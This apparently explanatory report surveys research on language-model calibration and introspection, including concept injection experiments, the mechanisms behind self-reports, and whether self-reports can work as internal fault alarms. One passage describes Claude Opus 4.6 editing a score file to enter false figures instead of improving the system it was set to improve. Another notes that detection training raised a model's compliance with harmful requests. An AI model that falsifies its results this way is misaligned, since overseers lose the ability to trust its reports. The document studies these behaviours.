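| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The forecasts were far too high and barely separated successes from failures. Seeing the finished code did not help, and may have made the separation slightly worse, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure.

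A model's forecasts during a task can become better calibrated without becoming more useful. Between the first and third quarters of a task, GPT-5.2-Codex's overconfidence fell from 32 percentage points to 12, but its AUROC stayed at 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, because it had become more pessimistic about everything. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points on tasks it went on to complete and by 38 on those it failed.

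Studies disagree about how confidence changes during a task. Barkan and colleagues found that several leading models grew more overconfident as they worked. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found that confidence was too high in the first quarter of a run, too low in the middle and too high in the last quarter. Part of that pattern comes from the mix of tasks, because long runs contribute unevenly to the quarters and mostly end in failure. A forecaster could therefore look skilful just by counting steps. The study recommends testing whether confidence adds predictive information beyond simple clues such as the step count.

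Models can also be overconfident when they forecast their success from the task description alone. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested this on tasks that models carry out by typing commands. Average forecasts exceeded the true success rate by 13 percentage points for the best-calibrated model and 38 for the worst. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points because the forecasts fell by less than the success rates did.

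*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from research mathematics. The researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures for which it put its chance of success at 50% or higher. They then removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model's average forecast for the remaining 87 was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). Its forecasts had a Brier score of 0.35 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.51.

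Yet the AUROC was 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time would have done well to try the conjectures with the highest forecasts first, but to ignore the percentages themselves. With only nine successes, though, the true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from barely above chance to about 0.9, and some of the successes were linked problems solved by a single argument.

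Confidence thus tends to be less informative about long tasks than about short questions, where *Know When You're Wrong* found that it distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones well. This is probably because a short answer depends mostly on what is already in the model's weights, while success on a long task also depends on obstacles the model has not yet encountered.

### How calibration breaks, and how to check

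A good calibration result applies to the questions, wording and model version that produced it. A change of subject matter can invalidate it. Moon recalibrated P(True) on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, with a threshold of 0.75. The procedure answered 29% of the new questions and scored worse than never answering. When Moon swapped the two sets, the procedure was merely too cautious. A user can check for this problem by measuring calibration again on questions with known answers from the intended subject. A few dozen may not be enough. For one model, Moon's threshold lost points when set with 100 labelled questions but gained points when set with 200.

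Wording can matter as much as subject. With the threshold still at 0.75, the models declined 35% of questions under one paraphrase of the scoring rule and 10% under another. Moon's specially trained model was even more sensitive. It answered 1% of questions at that threshold, but more than 90% when the prompt also asked it to keep its reply to a few words. A user can test for this by asking the same questions in several wordings and counting how many individual decisions change, because the overall rate could stay the same while many decisions reverse.

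After any further training, including a supplier's update, evaluators should test the old and new versions on the same labelled questions. They should compare both ECE and AUROC, because ECE alone would show that calibration had changed but not how serious the change was. If ECE has worsened and AUROC has not, refitting the confidence scale should be enough. A fall in AUROC means that the new version's confidence is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

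A model's confidence can also depend on how convincing an answer looks. One programming task described by Kaddour and colleagues was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the model forecast a 45% chance of success and sensibly warned that it might not know the setting's exact internal name. After a second copy of the model saw tidy, plausible code, the forecast rose to 82%, but the code failed. On tasks with known outcomes, a user can compare forecasts from before and after the model sees the answer. If they rise as much for failures as for successes, the model is responding to how the answer looks rather than whether it works.

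## How to test introspection by planting a known state

If a model writes that it keeps thinking about the sea, asking it more questions won't show whether that sentence depends on its activations, because the model generates those answers in the same way. Scientific American describes a case in which Claude said it had solved an equation with the textbook method. The network had done something different, but nothing in the explanation revealed this.

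In concept injection, researchers plant a pattern for a known concept, such as bread, in a model so that they know what it should report. Engineers did much the same when they tested Livingstone 2 on simulated faults. In both cases, success with a planted state does not show that the system would recognise one that arose by itself.

### The procedure step by step

Lindsey introduced the version of the test that most later studies have adapted. For the concept "bread", it runs as follows:

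1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record the activations at one layer, just before the reply begins.
2. Do the same with many other words, average the results and subtract the average from the activations for bread. Whatever the prompts have in common cancels out, and the remainder is the concept vector.
3. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half the trials. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
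4. While the model processes the question and writes its answer, multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it to the activations at the same layer.
5. Run other trials with the same question and no injection.
6. Grade the answers.

Suppose a layer had only three activations instead of thousands. If they were (5, 1, 2) for "bread" and averaged (2, 1, 3) for the other words, the bread vector would be (3, 0, −1). At strength 2, the researcher would add (6, 0, −2) to the layer's activations.

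The injection strength has to be chosen carefully, because models usually don't report a weak injection and a strong one dominates the answer. When Lindsey injected "dust" too strongly, the model described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. At still higher strengths, the output often became garbled.

Experimenters ask the model whether it detects an injected thought because naming the concept is weak evidence of introspection. A bread vector makes a model more likely to write "bread" whatever the question. Detecting the injection takes an extra step, since nothing in a pattern for bread indicates that someone put it there. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) tested two models designed differently from most language models. The experimenters supplied the opening words of the answer, including "Yes, I detect an injected thought", and left the model to fill in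 the concept. One model named 49 of 101 concepts correctly and the other 93 of 99. The paper notes that this does not establish that either would have detected the injection unaided.

Lindsey used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to grade the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, affirmed that a thought had been injected, named the right concept, and affirmed the injection before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes answers in which the model could have inferred the injection from its own text, as any reader could. In one such case, the model denied detecting anything, wrote the word "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and then changed its answer.

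### How often the models noticed

Lindsey tested nine released Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, on 50 randomly chosen words. The best two, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, reached the success rate of about 20% mentioned earlier when Lindsey injected the concept about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 control trials, the released models raised no false alarms.

Training affected the results as much as general ability did. Apart from the two Opus models, more capable models did not reliably do better. Some unreleased variants that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests often reported injections that had not happened. Models that had completed only the first stage of training also raised many false alarms, and none could distinguish injection trials from control trials.

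Opus 4.1 was best at detecting abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random patterns had to be much stronger than concept vectors before the model detected any, and even then it reported only 9 out of 100.

Some failures would have been obvious to an outsider. After an injection of "ocean", the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The successes often contained details that nobody could check. When the injected concept was "constellations", the model added that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared vividly in its processing. The experiment can confirm that the model detected an injection and named it correctly, but not that anything appeared vividly.

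All these results come from a prompt that described what to look for. Lindsey also asked the model "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment. This is closer to ordinary use, where nobody warns the model of a possible fault. Injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers gave any sign that the model had recognised the concept.

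### What such a report would be worth

A system that raises no false alarms in 100 trials could still have a false alarm rate near 3%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in 100 trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 3%.

Suppose something disturbs a model's activations on one occasion in 1,000, and the model detects 20% of these disturbances but also reports one on 3% of the occasions when there was none. By the same base-rate calculation as for plant alarms, 1,000 occasions would produce on average 0.2 true reports and about 30 false ones, so only about 0.7% of the reports would be true.

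The actual false alarm rate may be far lower, but it would have to be about 0.02% for even half the reports to be true. Ruling out a higher rate with the same confidence would take around 15,000 control trials with no false alarms.

An answer of "no" would also be weak evidence. Because the model misses four out of five disturbances, a "no" lowers the chance of a disturbance only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,200. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the 20% figure comes from a layer and strength that Lindsey selected after trying many, while a natural disturbance could occur at any layer and strength.

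### Telling thoughts from text, and intended words from planted ones

An injected pattern might work by making the model hallucinate a word in the text it is reading. To test this, Lindsey showed models a sentence while injecting an unrelated word over it. The models had to name the word they were thinking about in one run and copy out the sentence in another. The grading model scored the first task by choosing which of ten words best matched the answer, so chance was 10%. All the models did both tasks well above chance, so the injected word had not simply replaced the text. The two Opus models again did best, but their performance fell substantially when Lindsey removed the instruction "Answer immediately". *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) adapts the test to models that can process images, which have to name both the main object in a picture and any injected thought.

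Another experiment tested reports about intentions. Lindsey asked a model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote the reply for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the experiment but injected the vector for "bread" into the model's activations for the earlier sentence. This time the model more often accepted "bread" as its own choice and made up a reason for it.

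Injecting "bread" before the planted reply led the model to claim a word it had never chosen. Injecting some other word did not have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the reply. The model's answer therefore depended on the activations that came before the reply. But the planted state also made that answer false, just as a stuck sensor can make a working control panel show the wrong temperature.

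This experiment worked best at a layer just over halfway through the network, where the main detection test worked less well. Lindsey concludes that the models probably use several narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability to introspect. If so, a model that passes one of these tests may still fail the others.

The last experiment tested whether models could control their internal states by telling them to copy an unrelated sentence while either thinking or *not* thinking about aquariums. Lindsey measured how closely the activations matched the aquarium vector. The match was closer when models were told to think about aquariums, but even when they were told not to, it was often closer than the match with vectors for unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as an instruction. All the models showed a difference between the two instructions,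 though Lindsey points out that controlling a state may not require introspection. In Opus 4.1, the match disappeared by the last layer, so the extra "thought" had no effect on the text.

### How the network arrives at yes or no

Outsiders cannot examine the weights of Claude models, so researchers looking for the mechanism behind introspection have turned to models whose weights are public. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma3-27B, a 62-layer Google model, using 500 concepts. They used a tool that splits each layer's computation into features that each respond to a particular kind of content.

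They found that the model answers "no" by default. Features in the later layers, which they call gates, push the answer towards "no" and are usually most active when nothing has been injected. A much larger number of features, called evidence carriers, appear soon after the injection point and become more active as the injection gets stronger. Each evidence carrier responds to certain kinds of disturbance, and together they can suppress the gates enough for the model to answer "yes". This works like an alarm that adds up many weak residuals and goes off when the total passes a threshold.

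Macar and colleagues tested this account by changing the gates directly. When they returned the leading gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' suppressed values into runs with no injection, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1% of cases. The gates are therefore a cause of the answer, though not the only one. No small group of evidence carriers was essential, because hundreds of thousands of them each contribute a little.

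Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers. A model can thus register that something is odd without identifying it.

The ability to detect injections appeared during preference training. After pretraining alone, Gemma reported an injection in 42.3% of control trials, about as often as in real ones. Macar and colleagues traced the change in OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published a version from each stage of training. The model still could not tell injections from controls after learning to imitate example answers, but once it had learned to prefer better answers to worse ones, it detected some injections with almost no false alarms. Training on the better answers alone did not have this effect, and the researchers do not know what the comparison adds. Moon found that preference training made small open models more overconfident on multiple-choice questions, so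 the same kind of training can improve one sort of self-report and worsen another.

The low detection rates may partly reflect a reluctance to report. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, but false alarms also rose from zero to 7.3%. If one occasion in 1,000 involved a real disturbance, fewer than 1% of the modified model's reports of a disturbance would be true.

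A different change had no such cost. The researchers trained a single vector that they added to the activations on every run, whether or not they injected a concept. On 100 concepts that they had not used in training, it raised detection by 75 percentage points with no false alarms. They think that it mainly makes the model more assertive when it has something to report. They also caution that most of their evidence comes from one model in a highly artificial situation, and that the mechanism may not extend to other kinds of self-report. (Whether a correct "yes" shows anything more than a reaction to an anomaly, or a bias towards "yes", is a separate question.)

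### Information that fades before the answer

In Lindsey's main test, the injection continues while the model answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by stopping the injection before they asked the question. They injected one of nine concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation. A language model stores some of its earlier computations for later use, and the model could detect the injection only through these. The researchers also supplied the words "The answer is" and measured the probability that "yes" would come next, which can reveal effects too small to see in ordinary answers.

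When the model received only an accurate description of the experiment, injection raised the probability of "yes" only slightly, from 0.2% to 0.3%. When it also received a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probability rose to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one.

Other results complicate the natural explanation that better information helped the model find the right evidence. When the researchers asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", the model was right 84% of the time when meaningless filler text replaced the document. (This figure averages accuracy with and without an injection, so chance is 50%.) With the accurate description of the experiment and the informative document, it was right only 70% of the time. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document *reduced* accuracy from 75%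 to 38%. A prompt that improves one model's self-reports can worsen another's, so evaluators need to test each model separately.

The researchers also looked for the answer inside the network by applying the model's last step, which produces the token probabilities, to earlier layers. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% at around layer 60 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Information about which concept they had injected rose and then fell in a similar way. With the best prompt, a readout near the end of the network identified "programming" in 99.9% of cases and "death" in 89%, but it never identified "cats" or "bread".

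An outsider would therefore have learned more by reading layer 60 than by asking the model. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the model to deny unusual abilities, or that it answers "no" by default when a question is unfamiliar. The gates in Gemma could be doing something similar, but nobody has tested whether Qwen has them. The researchers acknowledge that a readable trace of the concept shows that its effects persisted, not that the model recognised them.

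### Training a model to detect injections

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models on examples with 500 concepts. The examples included clean runs, random noise and prompts that suggested the wrong concept. They then tested the models on 121 new concepts. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, improved from 7.9% to 95.5% detection and named the concept correctly on 71.2% of injection trials. It raised no false alarms in 125 clean trials. The weakest model reached only 43.3%.

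The low rates in untrained models are therefore not a fixed limit. But 125 clean trials cannot rule out a false alarm rate as high as 2.4%. If the rate were that high and a real disturbance occurred on one occasion in 1,000, only about 4% of the best model's reports would be true.

The trained detectors also rarely recognised disturbances unlike those in their training. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa calculated concept vectors by other methods, detection rates were 64% to 96% for vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors, but 1% to 9% for equally strong vectors that pointed elsewhere. Industrial detectors that learn to sort faults into known types have a similar weakness.

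Learning to detect the injections did not protect the models from them either. In one test, the researchers injected vectors that pushed the models towards a particular wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B gave that answer in 14% of cases before detection training and 40% after it, partly because the untrained models more often produced nonsense, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

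Training also damaged other abilities. Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 83% to 13%, though the damage to the Qwen models was smaller. The best detector, Qwen 2.5 32B, complied with 23% of harmful requests even without an injection, up from 1% before training. A developer who wanted a model to report disturbances would have to weigh that benefit against the faults training introduced.

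### What a model cannot put into words

Even a model that does report its internal states may have access to only part of its processing. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic study, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tried to identify that part by looking for patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word later, even if it isn't about to say it.

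For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer, at the same point in the text and at later ones. Averaging these effects over 1,000 texts gave a matrix, J, for each layer. To score every token in the vocabulary, they multiplied the layer's activations by J, rescaled the result, and multiplied it by W, the matrix the model uses to turn its final layer into token scores. The highest scores show which words the model is disposed to produce. Each word corresponds to a pattern in the activations. About 25 of these patterns are typically active at a time, and together they account for less than 10% of the variance in the activations.

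Gurnee and colleagues then split concept vectors like Lindsey's into a part made of word patterns, which contained 6–7% of a vector's variance, and a remainder, which contained the rest. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another, such as replacing soccer with rugby. Swapping only the word-pattern part moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials. Swapping only the remainder, scaled to the same strength, did so on 5%, and even that effect disappeared when the researchers prevented the remainder from reactivating the word patterns.

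A version of the injection test gave much the same result. It measured only whether the model could name the injected concept, because the researchers supplied the claim that the model had detected a thought. With no injection, the model's most likely answer was "elephant". The method also covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it probably misses some of what a model can report.

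A model may not mention everything it could put into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score. The model instead edited the file that contained the score, and the researchers found the pattern for "manipulation" in its activations as it entered the false figures.

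A model's report can also differ from the information that guides its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the word pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed when a passage changed language partway through. The model evidently used different routes to detect an oddity and to name the language, as Gemma did to detect and name an injection.

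A model seems to do much of its ordinary work without these word patterns. When the researchers suppressed the most active ones, the model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on multi-step reasoning problems fell to near zero. A fault in the routine processing might therefore affect the output without the model being able to report it.

A model can report some of this hidden information once a question calls for it. Sonnet 4.5 can break lines at a consistent width, which requires tracking their length, but no number appeared among the word patterns while it did so. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the number appeared there and the model reported it. Asking about a specific fault may likewise reveal something that asking "Is anything wrong?" would not, but someone has to suspect the fault first.

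## How to rule out other explanations of a correct self-report

When researchers change a model's activations and the model then answers yes more often, the change must have caused the extra yes answers. But it may have done so without the model detecting anything about its own state. Several other mechanisms can produce the same answer, and each needs its own control experiment.

### A push towards yes

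Injecting a concept into a language model could make it say yes to everything. It would then say yes when asked whether a concept had been injected, but this correct answer would be no more informative than a "wiring fault" lamp on a car's dashboard when the fault lights every lamp. To check for this, researchers inject the same concepts and ask about something else. Lindsey asked questions whose correct answer is no, and found that the injections did not make the Claude models say yes more often.

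The 2026 forum study *Introspection or entropy?* explains how counting answers can hide a bias toward "yes". A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. If the model has to choose between "yes" and "no", and d is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", the probability of yes is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Suppose an injection adds 3.2 to d whatever the question. For a question about injected thoughts, d might rise from −4 to −0.8, which raises the probability of yes from 2% to 31%. For a question about whether the Earth is flat, d might rise from −10 to −6.8, which leaves the probability of yes at only 0.1%. Someone who counted answers would conclude that the injection had affected only the first question.

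In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) compared the scores themselves in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They injected concepts at eight layers and five strengths, then asked the model either whether it had detected an injected thought or an absurd question, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. With the strongest injection at the first layer, d rose by 3.19 for the question about injections and by 3.22 for the absurd ones. Across all 40 settings, the shifts for the two kinds of question were almost equal in size and correlated at 0.999. Without the absurd questions, the model would have appeared to detect injections with up to 97% accuracy.

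*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, by three of the same researchers (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026), uses this result to argue that yes-or-no questions cannot measure introspection in small models. But an appendix to the paper cites the same correlation as evidence of genuine detection. That can't be right, because if answers to the two kinds of question are almost perfectly correlated, a yes to either gives no information specific to injections.

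The forum study repeated the comparison on 14 open models and got a less clear result. On average, injection shifted answers to the question about injections no more than answers to the factual questions. But the difference varied by model, from 4.1 more for the injection question in the smallest Qwen model to 2.8 less in the 32-billion-parameter one.

The study also suggests that many models don't have a general bias towards yes under injection. Several shifted towards *no* when the question was "Is the Earth round?" Injection seems to weaken whatever answer a model was confident of, shifting it towards the opposite answer. This explains the results for factual questions well, but it doesn't fully explain those for "Was this a control trial?", where some models shifted in a direction that neither this explanation nor a yes bias predicts.

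Whether injection creates a general bias toward answering yes may depend on model size. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two of the largest open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. On simple questions whose correct answer was no, injection lowered the odds of a yes inside the network, whereas a general bias would have raised them.

In a harder set of controls, the wording of the experiment stayed the same, but the question was about something the model could not have detected. At many layers, Qwen said that another model had received an injection as often as it said so of itself. Even at one of the better settings, on 29% of trials it claimed to feel as though it had hands, and on 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than its rate for the real question at that layer, so some of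 its reports seem specific to its own state. Still, a large share of its yes answers could come from a willingness to affirm strange claims in this setting.

### Asking where instead of whether

Hahami and colleagues responded to their own result by changing the test so that pushing the model towards answering yes would not improve its score. They showed Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, injected a concept while the model processed one of them, and asked which one it was. They tested the injection at each of the ten positions, so a preference for one position, such as the first, could not raise the score. At the best setting, the model chose correctly 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. In a second test, with two sentences and two injection strengths, it identified the stronger injection 83% of the time, against 50% by chance.

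Both abilities depended on injecting the disturbance in the first few layers, and performance fell to chance when it was injected later. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the network needs several more layers to use the disturbance before it fades.

The fine-tuning paper applied the new tests to six models. At their best settings, all but the smallest did well above chance, but the averages were much lower. Over all the layers and strengths in one set of tests, untrained Llama 3.1 8B found the right sentence out of ten only 16.8% of the time. Like Lindsey's 20%, the results at the best settings are a poor guide to everyday use.

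The researchers then trained Llama models on the sentence task. The smallest, with a billion weights, improved from 9.6% to 60.6% on average, but the 8-billion-weight model reached only 28.3%. When trained on random patterns instead of concepts, the smallest model reached just 14.9%. The researchers also report that the training carried over to comparing strengths, where the smallest model's average rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. But chance on that task is 50%, so its average only rose from below chance to about chance, although it was perfect at its best settings.

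These tests are good evidence that models can use information about their activations that is not in the text, because the sentences stay the same while the injection moves. But the model is told in the prompt that one sentence contains an injection, so it only has to locate it. A fault alarm has to detect a disturbance without being told that there is one.

### Detecting an injection or detecting something odd

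In Lindsey's experiment, the statements "someone has altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true on the same trials, so a model could pass by reacting to anything unusual. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding a third kind of trial, which they call "gaslight". In these trials, they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept, such as rivers, and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

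On the ordinary trials, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of correct detections. But when they could answer only "injection" or "nothing", both also reported injections after a prompt that said they were obsessed with something, such as rivers. The limited choice of answers partly explains this, since a model that has just read such a prompt has some reason not to answer "nothing".

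Singh and colleagues therefore ran a fairer version with a third possible answer, manipulation through the text. Llama scored near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen3 mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also did well with two options and failed with three. Singh and colleagues write in their introduction that four open models often mistook the prompt for an injection, but the models did not all fail in the same way. Qwen2.5 72B, for instance, almost never reported an injection in any condition.

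Singh and colleagues claim that a correct "yes" in the original test does not show that the model detected an intervention in its activations. They don't conclude that these models are unable to introspect. A model could represent its own state correctly without knowing whether a prompt or a researcher had produced it, and they think training could probably teach models to tell the difference.

The models' wrong guesses also suggest that they detected injections without identifying even part of the content. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 different concepts into Qwen and Llama and found that both models often detected an injection without being able to name the concept. Qwen reported an injection on 54% of trials at its best layer for detection, but named the right concept on at most 14% at any layer. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 75% of Qwen's wrong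 guesses and 21% of Llama's. If the models had picked up part of the content, some wrong guesses should have been related to the injected concept, as "ship" is to "ocean". Instead, they tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words regardless of the injection.

Lederman and Mahowald found no false alarms in 30 control trials on Qwen and 50 on Llama, but that is too few trials to rule out false alarm rates of 9% for Qwen and 5% for Llama.

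Their other experiments suggest where the correct names come from. In one, they replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the concept itself, such as "Bread". At every layer they tested, this helped the model name the concept more than it helped the model detect the injection. In another, they stopped injecting at the end of the question, and correct naming dropped sharply but detection did not. This fits the earlier point that a continuing injection makes a model likely to write the concept's name in any answer.

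The forum study tested this by injecting one concept into a model and asking about another. A model injected with "masquerades" should say no when asked whether it detects a thought about oceans. None of the 14 models was significantly more likely to say yes when asked about the injected concept than when asked about a different one.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have the best evidence on the other side, because they stopped injecting the concept before they asked the question. One of the team objected that the forum study's continuing injection adds noise and makes it impossible to separate recognition from a push towards the word. In their own experiment, the model's choice among nine concepts still contained up to 1.05 bits of information about the right one, out of a possible 3.17 (log₂ 9). Generic noise could not produce that information.

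Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection may have made the model more likely to output the concept's name even after the injection ended, without the model recognising anything. In a post about the study, *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, the Qwen team reports that vague, poetic and even technically wrong descriptions of introspection in the prompt increased detection about as much as accurate ones did. So the prompts probably did not work by teaching the model where to look.

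### Answers that are already in the text

Some experiments derive labels from a model's natural activations, instead of planting anything, and test whether the model can predict them. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) used short statements such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". They calculated a number from the activations each statement produced and used it to sort the statements into two groups. The model then saw examples labelled by group and had to label new statements. Its accuracy was well above chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

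A label that comes from a model's activations may also be predictable from the words in the text. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the same task, using only the numbers that represent the text before the first layer processes it, and it matched or beat the model. They also scrambled the ethical labels used to find one of the activation patterns, which removed the pattern's link to the meaning of the statements. The model's accuracy then fell almost to what it would have scored by always choosing the more common label.

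The scrambled labels are the weaker evidence, because a model might be able to read meaningful patterns in its activations but not arbitrary ones. Ji-An and colleagues found that models did better with patterns people can interpret, which Hahami and colleagues take as a sign of limited self-monitoring. But interpretable patterns are also the ones a model could most likely infer from the text alone.

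The same classifier method undermined a 2026 study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models had to report how strongly they held a belief that the prompt contradicted. For example, a model that knows Paris is the capital of France might read that the capital is Rome. For one of the two beliefs, Gemma 3 27B chose the right label out of three 48% of the time. A classifier that saw only pairs of names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time, even though it had no information that there was a conflict. Singh and colleagues suspect that it relied on simple properties such as how common the names are.

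Concept injection doesn't have this weakness, because the text is the same with and without an injection. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) avoided it another way, by training GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people, each with a random set of preferences that never appeared in the training text. In separate conversations, GPT-4o stated how heavily it had weighted each factor. Singh and colleagues report a correlation of 0.54 between the stated and actual weights, compared with 0.10 for an untrained version, which could rely only on common sense. The trained model was therefore using internal information, but it may have been recalling a fact about its preferences stored during training rather than observing how it made a choice.

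### What an equally informed outsider could predict

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained one language model to predict its own behaviour and a second, acting as an outside observer, to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate. Binder and colleagues acknowledged that the model might do this by simulation, silently working out the answer it would give and then reading off the detail it was asked to predict. Singh and colleagues accept that this is privileged access, but they point out that the model would be using its ordinary ability to answer and need not represent its own processing.

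Song, Lederman and colleagues argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They tested this with temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. Suppose a model writes a wild story and correctly infers that its temperature is high. Any reader of the story could make the same inference with the same amount of computation. Song and colleagues found that models could seem to introspect about their temperature and still fail this test.

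More recent evidence favours at least a limited kind of privileged access. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents Introspect-Bench, a set of tasks that models must answer without writing out any reasoning. In some tasks, a model predicts the fourth word of a reply it has not yet written, or which side it would take in an ethical dilemma after thinking it through. In others, it identifies which of five phrasings of a question led to one of its answers, or guesses a secret word from clues that it wrote. Overall, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021, meaning a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time).

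The other models had no training on the behaviour they were predicting, so they were easier to outperform than those in Binder's comparison. On the ethical dilemmas, Naphade and colleagues also compared GPT-5.2's predictions of its eventual choices with its immediate answers. The predictions came closer than the immediate answers to what it chose after reasoning, so it was not simply reporting its first reaction.

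They also showed how such an ability could arise without anyone training for it. They trained Qwen3 8B to answer each of 500 prompts with a randomly assigned word. Afterwards, the model could often answer "What will my first word likely be?" for those prompts, although it had never seen that question in training. It had learned to associate each prompt with a word, and that association was enough for the model to answer a question about itself.

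Self-prediction is of limited use for diagnosis. A model that has learned the wrong date for a battle can correctly predict that it will give that date without any indication that the date is wrong.

### What counts as introspection, and what makes a working alarm

Singh and colleagues describe a simple program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations passes a threshold. Whether this counts as introspection depends on the definition.

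*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition of introspection, which requires only that a report be accurate and that the state it describes helped to cause it. The threshold program meets this definition whenever its message is true. It fails Song and colleagues' definition if an outsider can read the activations, because measuring their size from outside takes no more computation. Lindsey adds two requirements to accuracy and a causal link. The state's influence on the report must not pass through text the model has already written, and the model must register the state as its own before or while reporting it. The threshold program does not register states in this way, and neither does a thermometer, which the forum study uses as an example of a device whose readings are accurate but would not be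 called introspection.

Singh and colleagues also require the system to represent its own processing, and they compare this with a program that can obtain a description of its variables as well as use them. They admit they have no direct test for such a representation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. Lederman and Mahowald require less, and count detection without identification as real introspection. They compare it to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up the details. The two papers report fairly similar behaviour, so much of their disagreement is over what the word "introspection" means.

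That disagreement matters much more for deciding whether a model is aware of itself than for detecting a problem, because a detector can work without understanding what it detects. Even the general push towards answering yes could be used to detect injections in Llama 3.1 8B. But asking the model whether humans can breathe underwater would work just as well as asking about its activations, and the same push could distort its other answers.

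If a model's self-reports are used as an alarm, the internal disturbance has to cause the report, and it also matters what else can trigger one. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 involves a disturbance inside the network and 20 in 1,000 contain a prompt that pushes the model towards some topic. If the model reports half of each as an injection, it will raise 20 false alarms for every real one, so only about 5% of its reports will be right. That could be acceptable to a user who also wants to know about odd prompts, but not to one looking for tampering.

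An alarm based on the size of the activations would miss a disturbance that left their size unchanged. Singh and colleagues suggest testing for this with cases in which the activations are large but nobody has intervened, and cases in which someone has intervened but the activations are not large. They propose the test as a way to find out what a state represents, but it would be equally useful to an engineer who doesn't care about that. Song and colleagues' comparison can also help a user choose between the model's own report and an external check on the activations. If an external check that takes little compute does as well as the report, the user should choose the check, because a prompt can't instruct it to give a different answer.

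### Models that outsiders cannot test

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) repeated the main injection experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. It also examined whether models deny having mental states because of how they have learned to describe themselves, which would lower their detection rates for reasons unrelated to their access to their internal states.

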